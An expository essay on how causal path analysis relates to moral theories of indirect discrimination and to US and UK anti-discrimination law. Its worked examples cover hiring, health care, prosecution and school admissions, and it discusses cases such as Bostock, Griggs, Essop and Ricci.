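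In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman (2020) mentions two possible reasons why women earn less than men. People may steer women into badly paid fields, and fields that attract many women may pay less for that reason. The complaint about steering concerns how women came to choose their fields, but the complaint about pay would stand even if they chose freely. A woman who becomes a nurse because she loves nursing hasn't agreed to lower pay on the grounds that most nurses are women.

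At the construction firm whose paths add up, 60 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women had an unbroken work history, and this difference lowered women's hiring rate by 6 percentage points. Suppose the 30-point difference in work histories has three equal sources:

| Why women have more gaps | Difference in work histories | Effect on hiring |
|---|---|---|
| They preferred to stay at home with their children and could have afforded child care | 10 points | 2 points |
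| They could find no child care that opened early enough for site work | 10 points | 2 points |
| Other construction firms rejected them because they were women | 10 points | 2 points |

Under the choice test, the firm can defend the 2 points that come from preference but not the 2 that come from rejection. People will disagree about the remaining 2, which come from child care. A woman who stays at home because nobody else can look after her child has made a decision, but she had no reasonable alternative. Nabi and Shpitser, who reject the path through children, would presumably not excuse the preference for staying at home either. So the firm can defend 0, 2 or 4 of the 6 points, depending on the view of choice.

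The firm can't easily find out which women are which, because an application form shows only the gap. It could ask why, but a manager who dislikes hiring mothers could use the answers to reject them.

### The duty not to compound an injustice

The women whom other firms rejected have a more specific complaint than a lack of choice. A company that turns them down because of the resulting gaps adds to the harm of the earlier discrimination. In 1969, a US appeals court considered a paper company whose seniority system kept Black workers out of its better-paid jobs. The court held that an employer whose system carries past discrimination into the present is still discriminating, except to the extent that safety and efficiency require it. *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (Hellman, 2017) develops this idea into a general moral duty.

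On Hellman's account, someone compounds an injustice if their action worsens the harm of that injustice and they take the injustice or its effects as their reason for acting. For example, an entrepreneur might open a shop near a competitor who is struggling after a robbery. The new shop worsens the harm of the robbery, but the entrepreneur compounds the injustice only if the robbery, or the difficulty it caused, was a reason for opening the shop.

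Hellman's clearest example is a life insurer that charges a woman more because her partner has abused her. The higher price may accurately reflect her risk, since victims of domestic abuse are more likely to die in the coming year. But the insurer is adding a financial cost to the abuse, and doing so because of the abuse.

Employers are usually less directly involved. Hellman describes Aliyah, who lacks the skills employers want because the state unfairly underfunded her school. An employer who rejects her for lacking those skills may know nothing about the school. Hellman thinks the employer still compounds the injustice because it chooses its hiring criteria knowing that some people lack skills for unjust reasons, though it is less responsible than the state. To cover such cases, Hellman counts acting on the "immediate" effects of an injustice, as well as on the injustice itself, as compounding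 it.

This makes the duty relevant to mediators like work history. It also separates two problems that people often call biased data. If managers underrate women, their reviews are inaccurate, and better reviews would solve the problem. But a record of a career gap can be accurate even if discrimination caused the gap, so better data wouldn't help.

An employer rarely knows why a particular applicant has a gap. Hellman replies that people have to act on the best evidence they have, and that the duty is weaker when injustice is a less likely cause. At the construction firm, 70 per cent of women have a gap, including 10 per cent who have one because other firms rejected them for being women, so the chance that discrimination explains a given woman's gap is one in seven. That gives the firm some reason to discount the gap, but not a strong one. In *Sex, Causation, and Algorithms*, Hellman proposes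 a similar approach for courts when sex itself is the predictor. They should ask why sex predicts the trait, and presume against using sex if the likely reason is an earlier injustice.

Hellman accepts that the duty not to compound injustice doesn't cover all indirect discrimination. If men are stronger than women for biological reasons, an accounting firm that gives its applicants a strength test isn't compounding an injustice, but the test is objectionable. So a path can be illegitimate even if no earlier injustice affected its mediator.

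### Whether the duty reaches too far

Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, argues that the duty not to compound injustice also condemns decisions that wrong nobody. Suppose a state tests prisoners for a violent personality to decide whom to release early, and one prisoner fails because of the effects of childhood abuse. Eidelson thinks the state owes him only what it owes other prisoners who are equally badly off, equally responsible for their circumstances and equally dangerous. The state would use the same test in a world without child abuse, so it isn't making use of the abuse.

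Eidelson is more sympathetic to the objection when a decision-maker relies on the injustice itself. An insurer that treats abuse as just another pricing factor may seem to accept the abuse. But Eidelson thinks the wrong lies in what the insurer's action expresses, and that an employer who wants skilled workers doesn't express the same thing. On this view, a construction company that would value experience in any society doesn't wrong a woman in this way when it counts her career gap against her.

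Eidelson reports that Hellman stands by the original view and suggests that the two of them may have different intuitions. The disagreement is easier to assess by comparing two applicants with identical gaps, one caused by discrimination and the other by illness. If the company should make an allowance only for the first, the injustice matters in itself. If it should make the same allowance for both, the concern may be for people who are badly off through no fault of their own. Hellman leaves open whether people should also avoid compounding misfortune. Eidelson accepts the concern for the badly off but points out that it has no special connection with race or sex.

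A path-specific effect of sex measures only a difference between men and women. A man might have an employment gap because an employer unlawfully dismissed him for joining a union. Hellman's duty seems to protect him too, but his case adds nothing to the estimated harm to women. In *Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust*, Lippert-Rasmussen similarly objects to judging justice by group averages, because they ignore how benefits are distributed within each group.

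Eidelson prefers to explain the problem as one of *patterned inequality*, which follows visible lines such as race or sex and does special harm because of it. For example, employers who rarely see women working in construction may assume that women lack the skills, and women may then have little reason to acquire them. The case for breaking the pattern would be just as strong if no injustice had caused it. This account applies to the accountants' strength test and to minimum heights for prison guards, which Eidelson mentions as a rule that excludes women without compounding an injustice.

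To apply Hellman's theory, an analyst has to extend the graph backwards to find out what caused the mediator, whereas applying Eidelson's means extending it forwards to find out what the decision will do to the pattern. In Eidelson's example, a bank relaxes its lending criteria to help Black applicants. If many of them then default and lose their homes, the new criteria could worsen racial inequality even though they narrow the gap in lending. A study that stops at the lending decision could not detect this effect.

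Eidelson's theory fits the accounting firm better, but it gives a strange explanation of an individual's complaint. A woman the firm rejected would have a claim because hiring her would improve the pattern, not because the firm wronged her. That may be a good reason for a law, but it probably isn't what she means when she says the firm treated her unfairly. Hellman's theory explains her complaint better when the firm penalises her for someone else's discrimination.

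### What an innocent employer owes

A construction company may reasonably ask why it should make up for what other firms did. Hellman's main reply is that the duty gives the company a reason that other reasons can outweigh. For example, a person may leave a partner who became abusive after being abused, even though leaving will add to the partner's harm. An employer also has good reasons to want skilled staff, and Hellman allows that the duty may affect hiring only when applicants are almost equally qualified.

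The law can also spread the cost. If only one insurer stopped charging abuse victims more, it would have to charge its other customers more and could lose them to competitors. A law that forbids every insurer to use a history of abuse removes this disadvantage, and Hellman notes that many US states have passed such laws.

This reply works less well for hiring. An insurer can divide the cost among thousands of customers, but when a company has one vacancy, much of the burden falls on the applicant who loses the job, and he may have done no wrong either. The construction company might do better to test what applicants know about building. It could then hire any women who kept their skills through a career gap without giving up anything it needs. The difficult moral question would concern only the women who did lose skills because of the earlier discrimination.

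### How health researchers decide what to adjust for

Researchers who study unequal medical care often settle these questions in their definitions. The US Institute of Medicine's 2003 definition of a disparity excludes differences due to patients' needs, which is a test of relevance, and differences due to their preferences, which is a test of choice. The test of choice has the same weakness as the defence of Berkeley. If a patient refuses an operation because doctors treated her badly in the past, the definition may treat her lack of care as the result of a preference and exclude it.

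*Horizontal inequity in the utilisation of Continuum of Maternal Health care Services*, a study of maternity care in India, divides the factors differently. It lists a woman's age at marriage and her number of young children among the "illegitimate" influences, alongside caste and religion. Before agreeing that those two are illegitimate, some advocates of a choice test would want to know how freely she had married and had children.

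Jackson (2019), in *Meaningful causal decompositions in health equity research*, gives a way to state these judgements openly. It asks how much a disparity in health would shrink if doctors treated Black patients as they treat comparable white patients. The answer depends on which background factors, or *covariates*, the researcher considers "allowable":

- *Outcome-allowable* covariates are those that the researcher adjusts for when measuring the disparity in health. Age is a common example.
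- *Target-allowable* covariates are those on which treatment may depend in the imagined fairer system. Diabetes could be one, because it affects which treatment a patient needs.
- *Non-allowable* covariates should excuse neither a difference in health nor a difference in treatment. Researchers still need data on them to separate the effect of treatment from other causes.

Jackson's example concerns patients with high blood pressure. Doctors decide whether to intensify each patient's treatment, and six months later researchers check whose blood pressure is still too high. The numbers here are invented. Forty per cent of Black patients and 20 per cent of white patients have diabetes. Fifty per cent of Black patients and 80 per cent of white patients have private insurance. Within each group, diabetes and insurance are unrelated, and the groups do not differ in age or sex. The chances of intensified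 treatment and of high blood pressure six months later are

```
intensified treatment = 0.30 + 0.20 if diabetic
                             + 0.20 if privately insured
                             − 0.10 if Black

high blood pressure   = 0.60 − 0.50 if treatment intensified
                             + 0.10 if diabetic
                             + 0.10 if not privately insured
```

Doctors therefore intensify treatment for 50 per cent of white patients and 38 per cent of Black patients. Six months later, 39 per cent of white patients and 50 per cent of Black patients still have high blood pressure, a disparity of 11 points. The table shows how much of it would disappear if doctors treated Black patients at the rates for comparable white patients:

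| What makes a white patient comparable | Black patients' new treatment rate | Reduction in disparity | Remaining disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond age and sex | 50% | 6 points | 5 points |
| Diabetes | 54% | 8 points | 3 points |
| Diabetes and insurance | 48% | 5 points | 6 points |

Jackson recommends the approach in the middle row. Doctors should consider diabetes, so Black patients, who have it more often, should get intensified treatment more often than white patients. If doctors could also consider insurance, the fairer system would preserve the disadvantage of being uninsured. If they could consider neither, treatment would not reflect medical need. Jackson points out that published methods for estimating path-specific effects have each of these problems. The method by VanderWeele, Vansteelandt and Robins corresponds to the top row of the table, and the one by Zheng and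 van der Laan corresponds to the bottom row.

Common methods for estimating natural direct and indirect effects also adjust the disparity in health for diabetes and insurance. In this example, the adjustment would shrink the disparity from 11 points to 5, and equal treatment would remove the remaining 5. A hospital could then report that it had found the cause of the entire disparity, although the adjustment had excluded 6 of the original 11 points.

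Jackson thinks researchers may reasonably refuse to adjust health outcomes for diabetes, even though the doctors didn't cause it. Medicine can respond to existing illness, and when it fails to do so fairly, the disparity grows. But a measure that works for finding out what patients need can be a bad measure of how well a clinic performs. If a regulator ranked clinics by their disparities without adjusting for patients' existing illnesses, clinics that served poorer areas would look worse and might start to avoid difficult patients.

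### Measuring discrimination from earlier decisions

The economists Aislinn Bohren, Hull and Imas (2024), in *Systemic Discrimination*, measure how discrimination in one decision affects people in a later one. They start from people who are equally qualified when they enter the part of the process under study, and distinguish three quantities:

- *Direct discrimination* occurs when a decision-maker treats people differently because of their group, although all the other information about them is the same.
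- *Total discrimination* is the average difference in how the final decision-maker treats members of the two groups who were equally qualified at the start.
- *Systemic discrimination* is the part of this difference that arises from direct discrimination in earlier decisions. It would remain if the final decision-maker applied one rule to both groups.

Total discrimination is the sum of direct and systemic discrimination. Systemic discrimination is narrower than an indirect effect. In the construction firm example, the indirect effect through work history is 6 points, but only the 2 points that come from other firms' rejections count as systemic discrimination, provided the study includes those firms. Hellman's duty applies most clearly to the same 2 points.

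In one experiment, Bohren and colleagues sent fictitious applications to car companies in the United States. They varied whether the applicant's name sounded Black or white and whether the applicant had held a similar job before. The callback rates were:

| Applicant | White-sounding name | Black-sounding name | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experience | 25.6% | 13.2% | 12.4 points |
| One previous job | 31% | 27% | 4 points |

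An auditor who tested only experienced applicants would find a fairly small racial gap, but would miss that Black applicants are less likely to get the first job that gives them experience. Bohren and colleagues surveyed hiring managers, who estimated that 55 per cent of callbacks to inexperienced applicants lead to an offer. The median area in the study had eight suitable openings. If an inexperienced applicant applied for all eight and the companies decided independently, the chance of at least one offer would be about 70 per cent for a white applicant and 45 per cent for a Black one.

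Bohren and colleagues calculate that, at the median number of openings, systemic discrimination makes up about half of total discrimination in the second round of hiring. It matters less where there are very few jobs, because few people of either race get experience, and also where there are many, because nearly everyone gets it.

The exact share is uncertain because the data came from only 1,001 applications and the finding that experience narrows the racial gap is only marginally significant. The split also depends on which rule the analyst applies to both groups, as it did at the half-credit firm. Experience raised the callback rate by 13.8 points for Black applicants and 5.4 points for white ones. A 25-point shortfall in experience therefore lowers the callback rate by about 3.5 points under the rule for Black applicants and 1.4 points under the rule for white ones. Bohren and colleagues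 define systemic discrimination both ways and also give an average.

In their second experiment, nearly all the discrimination was systemic. Hiring managers judged applicants for technical jobs from résumés and recommendation letters. A language model had written the letters, some for a man and some for a woman with the same résumé. The managers' wage estimates were 21 per cent higher for applicants with male names and letters written for men than for those with female names and letters written for women. When the letters were the same, the gap was no longer statistically significant. As at Berkeley, someone who studied only the final decision would have found almost no bias against women.

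Calling such a gap systemic discrimination doesn't imply that the final employer did anything wrong. Bohren and colleagues distinguish cases where earlier discrimination affects the information about a worker from cases where it affects her actual productivity. If a letter undersells a woman, a manager who corrects for it gets a better worker. If an earlier employer refused to train her, making a fair allowance for that may mean passing over a more skilled applicant, so Hellman's duty is much more demanding in this case.

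### Choosing the stage at which to judge

The size of total discrimination depends on where the study begins. Bohren and colleagues imagine three economists who study whether doctors recommend cancer screening equally often to Black and white patients. A nurse records each patient's history before the doctor sees it.

One economist gives doctors identical files and finds slight discrimination against white patients. Another sends patients with identical histories to the nurse first and finds slight discrimination against Black patients, because the nurses describe white patients' histories in more serious terms and the doctors only partly correct for this. A third compares patients with the same cancer status and finds a large disadvantage for Black patients, who are less likely to know their family's medical history. All three results can be correct, because each economist counts a different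 set of earlier events as part of the process.

A prosecutor's decisions raise the same problem, because police have already decided whom to arrest. In the first version of their paper, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022) give an example in which discriminatory policing leads to longer criminal records, which then harm job applicants even if employers ignore race. Such records can also influence a prosecutor, like the one in the earlier example who ignored race but charged 80 per cent of arrestees with long records and only 20 per cent of the others.

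Suppose Black and white people commit a certain offence equally often, but police arrest 20 per cent of the Black offenders and 10 per cent of the white ones. Suppose also that more of the Black arrestees have long records because of heavier policing in the past.

| People compared | Black people charged | White people charged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrestees with long records | 80% | 80% | 1.0 |
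| All arrestees | 56% | 38% | 1.5 |
| Everyone who committed the offence | 11.2% | 3.8% | 2.9 |

A study that starts with the prosecutor's files finds no discrimination. One that starts at the arrest includes the effect of past policing on the records, and one that starts at the offence also includes the present arrests. The starting point should depend on the study's purpose. Comparing similar files makes sense for deciding whether the prosecutor personally treats Black arrestees worse. A legislature that wants to know why prosecutors charge so many more Black offenders should start at the offence, since most of the disparity might come from the police.

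Even a study of the prosecutor's decisions alone has to account for how police made the arrests. If police arrest white people only when the evidence is strong, but arrest Black people on weak evidence as well, a fair prosecutor would charge a smaller share of the Black arrestees. Equal charging rates would mean that the prosecutor was pursuing weak cases against Black people, just as equal admission rates at Berkeley could have concealed bias against better-qualified women.

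If the police were responsible for the longer records, they should answer for them, but that doesn't entitle the prosecutor to ignore how the records arose. Jackson's point about diabetes applies here, since a doctor can respond to an illness that someone else caused. The prosecutor also has less claim than the construction company to be an innocent outsider. Hellman assigns more responsibility for the effects of bad schools to the state than to a private employer, and a prosecutor acts for the same public as the police.

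The prosecutor could close the gap in charging rates by charging only 50 per cent of Black arrestees with long records. This would bring the overall rate for Black arrestees down to 38 per cent, the same as for white arrestees. But the prosecutor would still be charging 80 per cent of white arrestees with similar records, so this policy would create a large direct effect of race.

Giving records less weight for everyone avoids this problem. If the prosecutor charged 60 per cent of arrestees with long records and 30 per cent of the others, the gap would fall from 18 points to 9 without any direct effect of race. Discounting earlier arrests in heavily patrolled neighbourhoods, whatever the arrestee's race, would be more precise. An arrest there is often weaker evidence of frequent offending, so the prosecutor would have a reason to discount it even without a duty to make up for what the police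 did.

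## What the law asks about each path

The law has two doctrines that seem to match direct and indirect effects. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute, while *disparate impact* arises from a neutral practice. UK and EU law call their near equivalents direct and indirect discrimination. Grabowicz and colleagues accept that a direct effect of sex on hiring is disparate treatment, but they reject the claim that an indirect effect is disparate impact, because the law lets an employer use a relevant feature even if it depends on the attribute.

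Direct effects of race or sex are not always disparate treatment, and effects through a mediator sometimes are. A practice can also have an unlawful disparate impact even when race or sex has no causal effect on anyone's qualifications.

### Treating someone worse because of race or sex

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main US statute on discrimination at work. Its central clause, in the US Code's *Unlawful employment practices* (2008), makes it unlawful for an employer to reject, dismiss or otherwise discriminate against someone "because of" their race, color, religion, sex or national origin.

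The 1996 ruling that Pearl quotes, *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel Corporation* (available on FindLaw), shows how a court applies those words. Cathy Carson, who was white, sued after a white supervisor dismissed her and the company replaced her with another white employee. The lower court thought the replacement's race undermined her claim. The appeals court disagreed. It gave the example of an employer that keeps white workers who rank in the top half of its staff, but Black workers only if they rank in the top quarter. Dismissing a Black worker at the 60th percentile would be discrimination, even if the employer later hired another Black worker.

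Carson lost anyway. The company said she was a mediocre employee who didn't get on with her colleagues. She replied that a Black co-worker was more to blame and should have been let go instead. The court said its job was to decide whether race was the real reason for the company's decision, not whether the decision was sound.

The *Carson* test changes only the employee's race or sex, so the answer depends on what counts as staying the same. In *Mutatis Mutandis*, Alvarez and Ruggieri (2024) imagine a university that denies tenure to Clara and Mike, who have each published 12 papers, but grants it to Vincent, who has published 18. Clara is a mother, and 18 is roughly what she might have published if motherhood didn't reduce women's research time. Under this test, the right comparison is with Mike, so Clara has no claim of disparate treatment. Alvarez and Ruggieri don't think either comparison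 is always better, but they point out that the choice between them decides the case.

### A mediator defined by sex

In the US Supreme Court's *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the two sides changed the employee's sex but disagreed about what should stay the same. Gerald Bostock lost his job with a Georgia county after he joined a gay softball league. The Court heard his case together with those of a gay skydiving instructor and a transgender funeral home worker. An employer that fires gay people makes these decisions:

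| Employee | Attracted to | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Man | Men | Fires him |
| Woman | Men | Keeps her |
| Woman | Women | Fires her |
| Man | Women | Keeps him |

The employers wanted to compare a gay man with a lesbian. Sexual orientation then stays the same, and sex makes no difference. The Court compared a man attracted to men with a woman attracted to men, and sex decided the outcome. One can draw the policy like this:

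```
employee's sex ──────────────────────> gay or not ───> fired or not

^
sex the employee is attracted to ──────────┘
```

In this graph, sex affects the decision only through a mediator, yet the Court held that the policy was disparate treatment.

The Court reached this result by applying the test of *but-for causation*, which changes one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes. An event can have several but-for causes. If a crash happens because one driver runs a red light and the other fails to signal, each failure is a but-for cause. Sex therefore needn't be the only or main reason for a dismissal.

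The but-for test doesn't specify what to hold fixed when we imagine changing a person's sex. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection by Lily Hu that this can make the test circular. Suppose a manager fires a woman for rejecting his advances. If the employee had been a man and the manager had still been attracted to him, the manager might have fired him too. If we instead hold the manager's sexual orientation fixed, he would never have made the advances. We can't choose between these comparisons without first deciding whether mistreatment that arises from sexual attraction is mistreatment because of sex.

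The Court also made an argument that avoids some of this difficulty. It imagined a job application with a box for gay or transgender applicants to tick, and pointed out that nobody could write instructions for the box without the words "man", "woman" or "sex", or a synonym. An employer that rejects everyone who ticks the box is applying a rule about sex, even if it never learns any applicant's sex. The Court compared this to a box for applicants who are "black or Catholic".

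This suggests distinguishing a mediator that sex partly *defines* from one that sex only *influences*. The construction company's strength test is the second kind. Sex affects who passes, but the company can write complete instructions for the test, including what counts as passing, without mentioning sex.

The UK case *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990) has the same structure. Mr and Mrs James were both 61 when they went swimming at a council pool that was free for people over state pension age. That age was 60 for women and 65 for men, so only Mr James had to pay. The Court of Appeal held that this was not sex discrimination, because the council's reason for the rule mattered more than its effect. The House of Lords reversed that decision because Mr James would have swum free if he had been a woman of 61.

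An analyst who treated pension status as an ordinary mediator would find no direct effect of sex, since the pool charged men and women of the same pension status the same price. Hale (2017) later explained in *Essop and others v Home Office (UK Border Agency)* that *James* was direct discrimination because the council's criterion corresponded exactly with sex and was therefore a proxy for it. The correspondence was exact only among people aged 60 to 64, the range that mattered to Mr James, because women of those ages had reached pension age and men had not. At other ages, men and women had the same pension status.

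### Why averages and accuracy don't excuse the employer

A group average can hide disparate treatment. In *Phillips v. Martin Marietta*, an earlier case that the US Supreme Court discusses in *Bostock*, a company refused to hire women with young children but hired men with children of the same age. The company tended to favour women overall, but it still lost because Title VII protects individuals, and a mother with young children would have been treated better if she had been a man.

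*Phillips* also complicates Nabi and Shpitser's rejection of the path through children. If a company penalises mothers but not fathers, that is disparate treatment. If it rejects every parent of young children, and women applicants are more likely to be parents, the claim would normally be disparate impact. Under both policies, having children counts against some women, so "the path through children" is too vague to identify the legal claim.

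Even an accurate prediction may not be a defence. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer charged women more for their pensions because women live longer on average. The Court didn't dispute the statistic, but it ruled against the employer because any individual woman might pay more and still die as early as a man. Sex would pass a simple relevance test here, because it predicts pension costs. Title VII's exception for jobs that require a person of a particular sex is narrow and doesn't cover differences in average cost.

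### Intent without an effect, and an effect without intent

A claim of disparate treatment requires an employer to have treated the person differently on purpose, but the employer need not have disliked them. An employer that uses sex as a means to some other end still uses it intentionally. The Court in *Bostock* compared this to burning down a neighbour's house to improve the view, which is still arson.

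A measured direct effect doesn't establish this intent. The construction company's ten points count as a direct effect if the graph omits the strength test, but the company still gives everyone the same test with the same pass mark. A court would treat the test as a neutral practice, so the direct effect in this graph falls under disparate impact.

Intent can also exist without affecting the outcome. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a manager fires a woman because she is a woman, but a more senior manager would have fired her anyway for giving trade secrets to a competitor, so her sex makes no difference to whether she keeps her job. Since 1991, Title VII has allowed an employee to win by showing that sex was a "motivating factor" in the decision. If the employer proves that it would have made the same decision without that factor, the court can still find a violation,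 but it can't award damages or order the employer to rehire her.

*Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) says that lawyers rarely bring disparate treatment claims against automated systems because it is hard to attribute intent to a model. Some think that using a protected attribute as a model input should be grounds for a disparate treatment claim. That rule would bring the legal category closer to a direct effect, but it could also apply to developers who use data on sex to stop strength from becoming a proxy for sex.

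### Proxies chosen on purpose

In *James* the proxy had to match sex exactly. US law can cover much looser proxies if the decision-maker chose them in order to discriminate. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan 2025) discusses this in relation to the 2023 Supreme Court ruling against race-based university admissions. The ruling allows a university to consider how race has affected an applicant's life, for example if overcoming discrimination has made her courageous. But the Court warned universities that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly".

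Suppose East Asian applicants more often combine high test scores with many hours of volunteering. A university that marks down this combination to admit fewer East Asian applicants acts unlawfully, even if it never looks at anyone's race. According to Fagan, a university that marks it down for another reason may be acting lawfully. The path-specific effects could be the same in both cases, because they measure how the criterion affects each group, not why the university adopted it.

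A court therefore must infer the purpose from other evidence. Sometimes the proxy itself is strong evidence. Fagan cites the Supreme Court's example of a tax on wearing yarmulkes, which is plainly a tax on Jews. In *Village of Arlington Heights* (1977), by contrast, the Court upheld zoning that kept out cheaper housing, because the challengers had not proved a discriminatory purpose.

Most proxies fall between these cases. Fagan imagines a bank that predicts defaults from whether applicants have changed their surname and how many joint accounts they have. The two variables predict default well until a statistician adds marital status to the model. They then predict nothing, because they were useful only as signs of divorce. US lending law protects marital status, but the lending rules that Fagan quotes don't stop a lender from seeking credit information merely because it may reveal marital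 status. The bank's purpose matters, and so does whether it could predict defaults as well by other means.

It is also unclear how far the warning about indirect discrimination reaches when the purpose is to *increase* diversity. A school board in Virginia replaced the entrance exam at a selective high school with a policy that reserved places for the best students from each middle school. The share of offers to Asian American applicants fell from 73 to 54 per cent. A federal appeals court upheld the policy in 2023, in *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board*, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Fagan says litigants have nevertheless begun to challenge the use of neutral criteria to pursue diversity. The disagreement is about whether wanting a different racial mix is itself a racial purpose, and estimating the policy's effects can't settle that question.

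### The practice must cause the disparity

Disparate impact began with *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power, in North Carolina, required a high school diploma and passing scores on two general tests for its better jobs. *The Roots of Disparate Impact* explains that these requirements excluded Black applicants at a much higher rate than white applicants and had no significant relation to job performance. Under the ruling, according to FindLaw, a seemingly neutral practice can be unlawful even if the employer did not intend to discriminate, and the employer has to show that the practice measures ability to do the job.

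Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. A case now has three steps:

1. The worker shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity", in the statutory wording that Waxman, Lee and colleagues, in *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, quote.
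3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that a *less discriminatory alternative* would serve the same purpose and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

The causal claim in step 1 is about the practice, so the worker doesn't have to show that race or sex caused anyone to lack the qualification. An association between race or sex and the qualification can be enough, even if it isn't causal.

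Suppose a mine recruited its workers from one part of Europe a century ago, and their descendants still live in the same valley. The valley has a good welding school, so 80 per cent of applicants from there hold a welding certificate, compared with 20 per cent from elsewhere. Race makes no difference to these rates. Two thirds of white applicants come from the valley, compared with a sixth of Black applicants.

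```
white applicants with a certificate:  2/3 × 80% + 1/3 × 20%  =  60%
Black applicants with a certificate:  1/6 × 80% + 5/6 × 20%  =  30%
```

On these assumptions, changing an applicant's race but not where she lives would not change her chance of having a certificate, so race has no effect along this path. But a company that requires a certificate excludes 70 per cent of Black applicants and 40 per cent of white ones. The requirement causes that disparity, and the company would have to justify the requirement. Someone who tested only for effects of race would miss this legal claim.

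Even when sex affects the mediator, the effect of a practice can differ from the effect along a path. At the firm that gives women half credit for passing the strength test, the hiring gap is 28 points. If the firm stopped using the test, it would hire 22 per cent of men and 16 per cent of women, a gap of 6 points, so the test as the firm uses it adds 22 points. The path-specific effect through the test is only 6 or 12 points, depending on the direction of the comparison, because the rest is part of the direct effect of giving women less credit. A woman there could challenge the test as a neutral practice and the half credit as disparate treatment, but the 22 points include the effects of both.

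UK law takes the same view of causation. In *Essop*, the Home Office required staff to pass a general skills test before promotion. Black and minority ethnic candidates passed at 40.3 per cent of the white rate, and candidates aged 35 or over at 37.4 per cent of the rate for younger ones. Nobody knew why the rates differed. The Court of Appeal held that the claimants had to prove the reason, but the Supreme Court disagreed. Hale gives the example of chess, where women's lower average grades have no accepted explanation, but an employer that requires a high grade still puts women at a disadvantage.

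Hale writes that the reason for a group's disadvantage need not be unlawful or under the employer's control. There is therefore no need to sort women's career gaps by whether they came from preference, lack of child care or earlier discrimination. All three contribute to the disadvantage that the construction firm would have to justify. Not all women do more of the caring in their families, but enough do that a length-of-service rule disadvantages women as a group.

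The claimant must still have suffered the disadvantage herself. If a candidate failed the Home Office test because he turned up late or didn't finish it, the employer can use that in its defence. Clara is in a stronger position. If the university's publication rule disadvantages women and she was denied tenure because of it, she can make the university justify the rule without proving that she would have written exactly 18 papers as a man.

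The joined case of Mr Naeem, a Muslim prison chaplain, shows why the choice of comparison group matters. The Prison Service paid chaplains more as they gained years of service, but before 2002 it had employed Muslim chaplains only by the session. In 2011, Muslim chaplains earned £31,847 on average and Christian chaplains £33,811. Two chaplains with the same start date and appraisals would have earned the same. A lower court therefore compared only chaplains who had joined since 2002, and found no discrimination. The Supreme Court held that the comparison should include every chaplain on the pay scale. Adjusting for length of service would have removed the disadvantage Mr Naeem was complaining about.

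### A job-related practice can still lose

The second step resembles the test of relevance, but a court also has to decide how demanding the job is. Waxman and colleagues wrote their brief in a case about Philadelphia's transit police, who required applicants to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes. About 12 per cent of women passed, compared with almost 60 per cent of men. A federal appeals court held in 1999 that the cut-off had to reflect the *minimum* fitness needed to do the job successfully, so it was not enough that fitter officers did the job better. The transit authority later won by persuading the courts that its cut-off met this standard.

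The construction company could therefore justify selecting workers for strength but not the pass mark it chose, because a lower mark might exclude fewer women and still identify everyone who could do the work.

At the third step, suppose the company has proved that its test is job-related, but the weights have handles made for large hands. With smaller handles, women's pass rate would rise from 50 to 60 per cent and the test would predict performance just as well. If a woman proposes the smaller handles and the company refuses, she can win, even though most people accept the path from sex through strength to hiring as legitimate. Sorting paths into legitimate and illegitimate ones isn't enough to determine whether she can win, because the answer depends on another test that the company has never used.

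Finding an alternative is much harder when the practice is a large AI model. Cen and colleagues describe a worker who has shown that a tool for screening video interviews favours one group. She can't afford to train a comparable model, and the developer won't give her access to its data or model because it regards both as trade secrets. She has the burden of proof at this step, even though the employer knows far more about the tool.

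Cen and colleagues suggest that she could show that a better model exists without building it. At each level of accuracy, models of a given size can reduce the gap between groups only so far. They derive a formula for this limit, which an expert can fit by training as few as seven small models and then extend to the size of the employer's model. If the employer's model is far from the limit, there should be fairer models that are just as accurate. The method still requires some of the developer's data, and they tested it on synthetic data with one measure of fairness. It would help persuade a judge to order more disclosure, but it is less clear that an employer can "refuse to adopt" a model that nobody has made.

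Fagan would leave the burden on plaintiffs if they can get data for testing, since a defendant has little incentive to look hard for evidence against itself. Fagan also proposes comparing models by how much they rely on proxies. The bank should replace surname changes and joint accounts if it can use a variable that predicts default equally well and is less related to marital status. The change is easy to accept when accuracy stays the same. When accuracy falls slightly, Fagan suggests capping the use of proxies, which requires someone to decide how much accuracy to give up.

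### When fixing a disparate impact is disparate treatment

The construction company can't solve the problem by keeping its test and setting a lower pass mark for women. The 1991 amendments to Title VII forbid employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer that discards a test because of its results can also violate Title VII, as the Supreme Court held the city of New Haven had in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009).

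In 2003, the city's fire department held exams for promotion to lieutenant and captain. On the lieutenant exam, 58 per cent of white candidates passed, compared with 32 per cent of Black and 20 per cent of Hispanic candidates. The ten candidates eligible for immediate promotion were all white. The city feared that Black firefighters would sue for disparate impact, so it threw out the results. White and Hispanic candidates who had done well then sued for disparate treatment.

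The Supreme Court ruled for them five to four. The city had discarded the results because of the race of the people who passed, which it could do only if it had a strong basis in evidence for believing it would otherwise lose a disparate impact case. As Grabowicz and colleagues note, the majority thought the city couldn't argue that the exams were inconsistent with business necessity. The majority also found no strong evidence that the city had refused an equally good alternative.

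An employer that measures a large effect of race through a test therefore can't assume that it may cancel the results. It also needs evidence about steps 2 and 3. The majority said that an employer may consider *before* it gives a test how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. The construction company would face much less legal risk if it changed the handles before the next round of hiring than if it cancelled the last round because too few women had passed.

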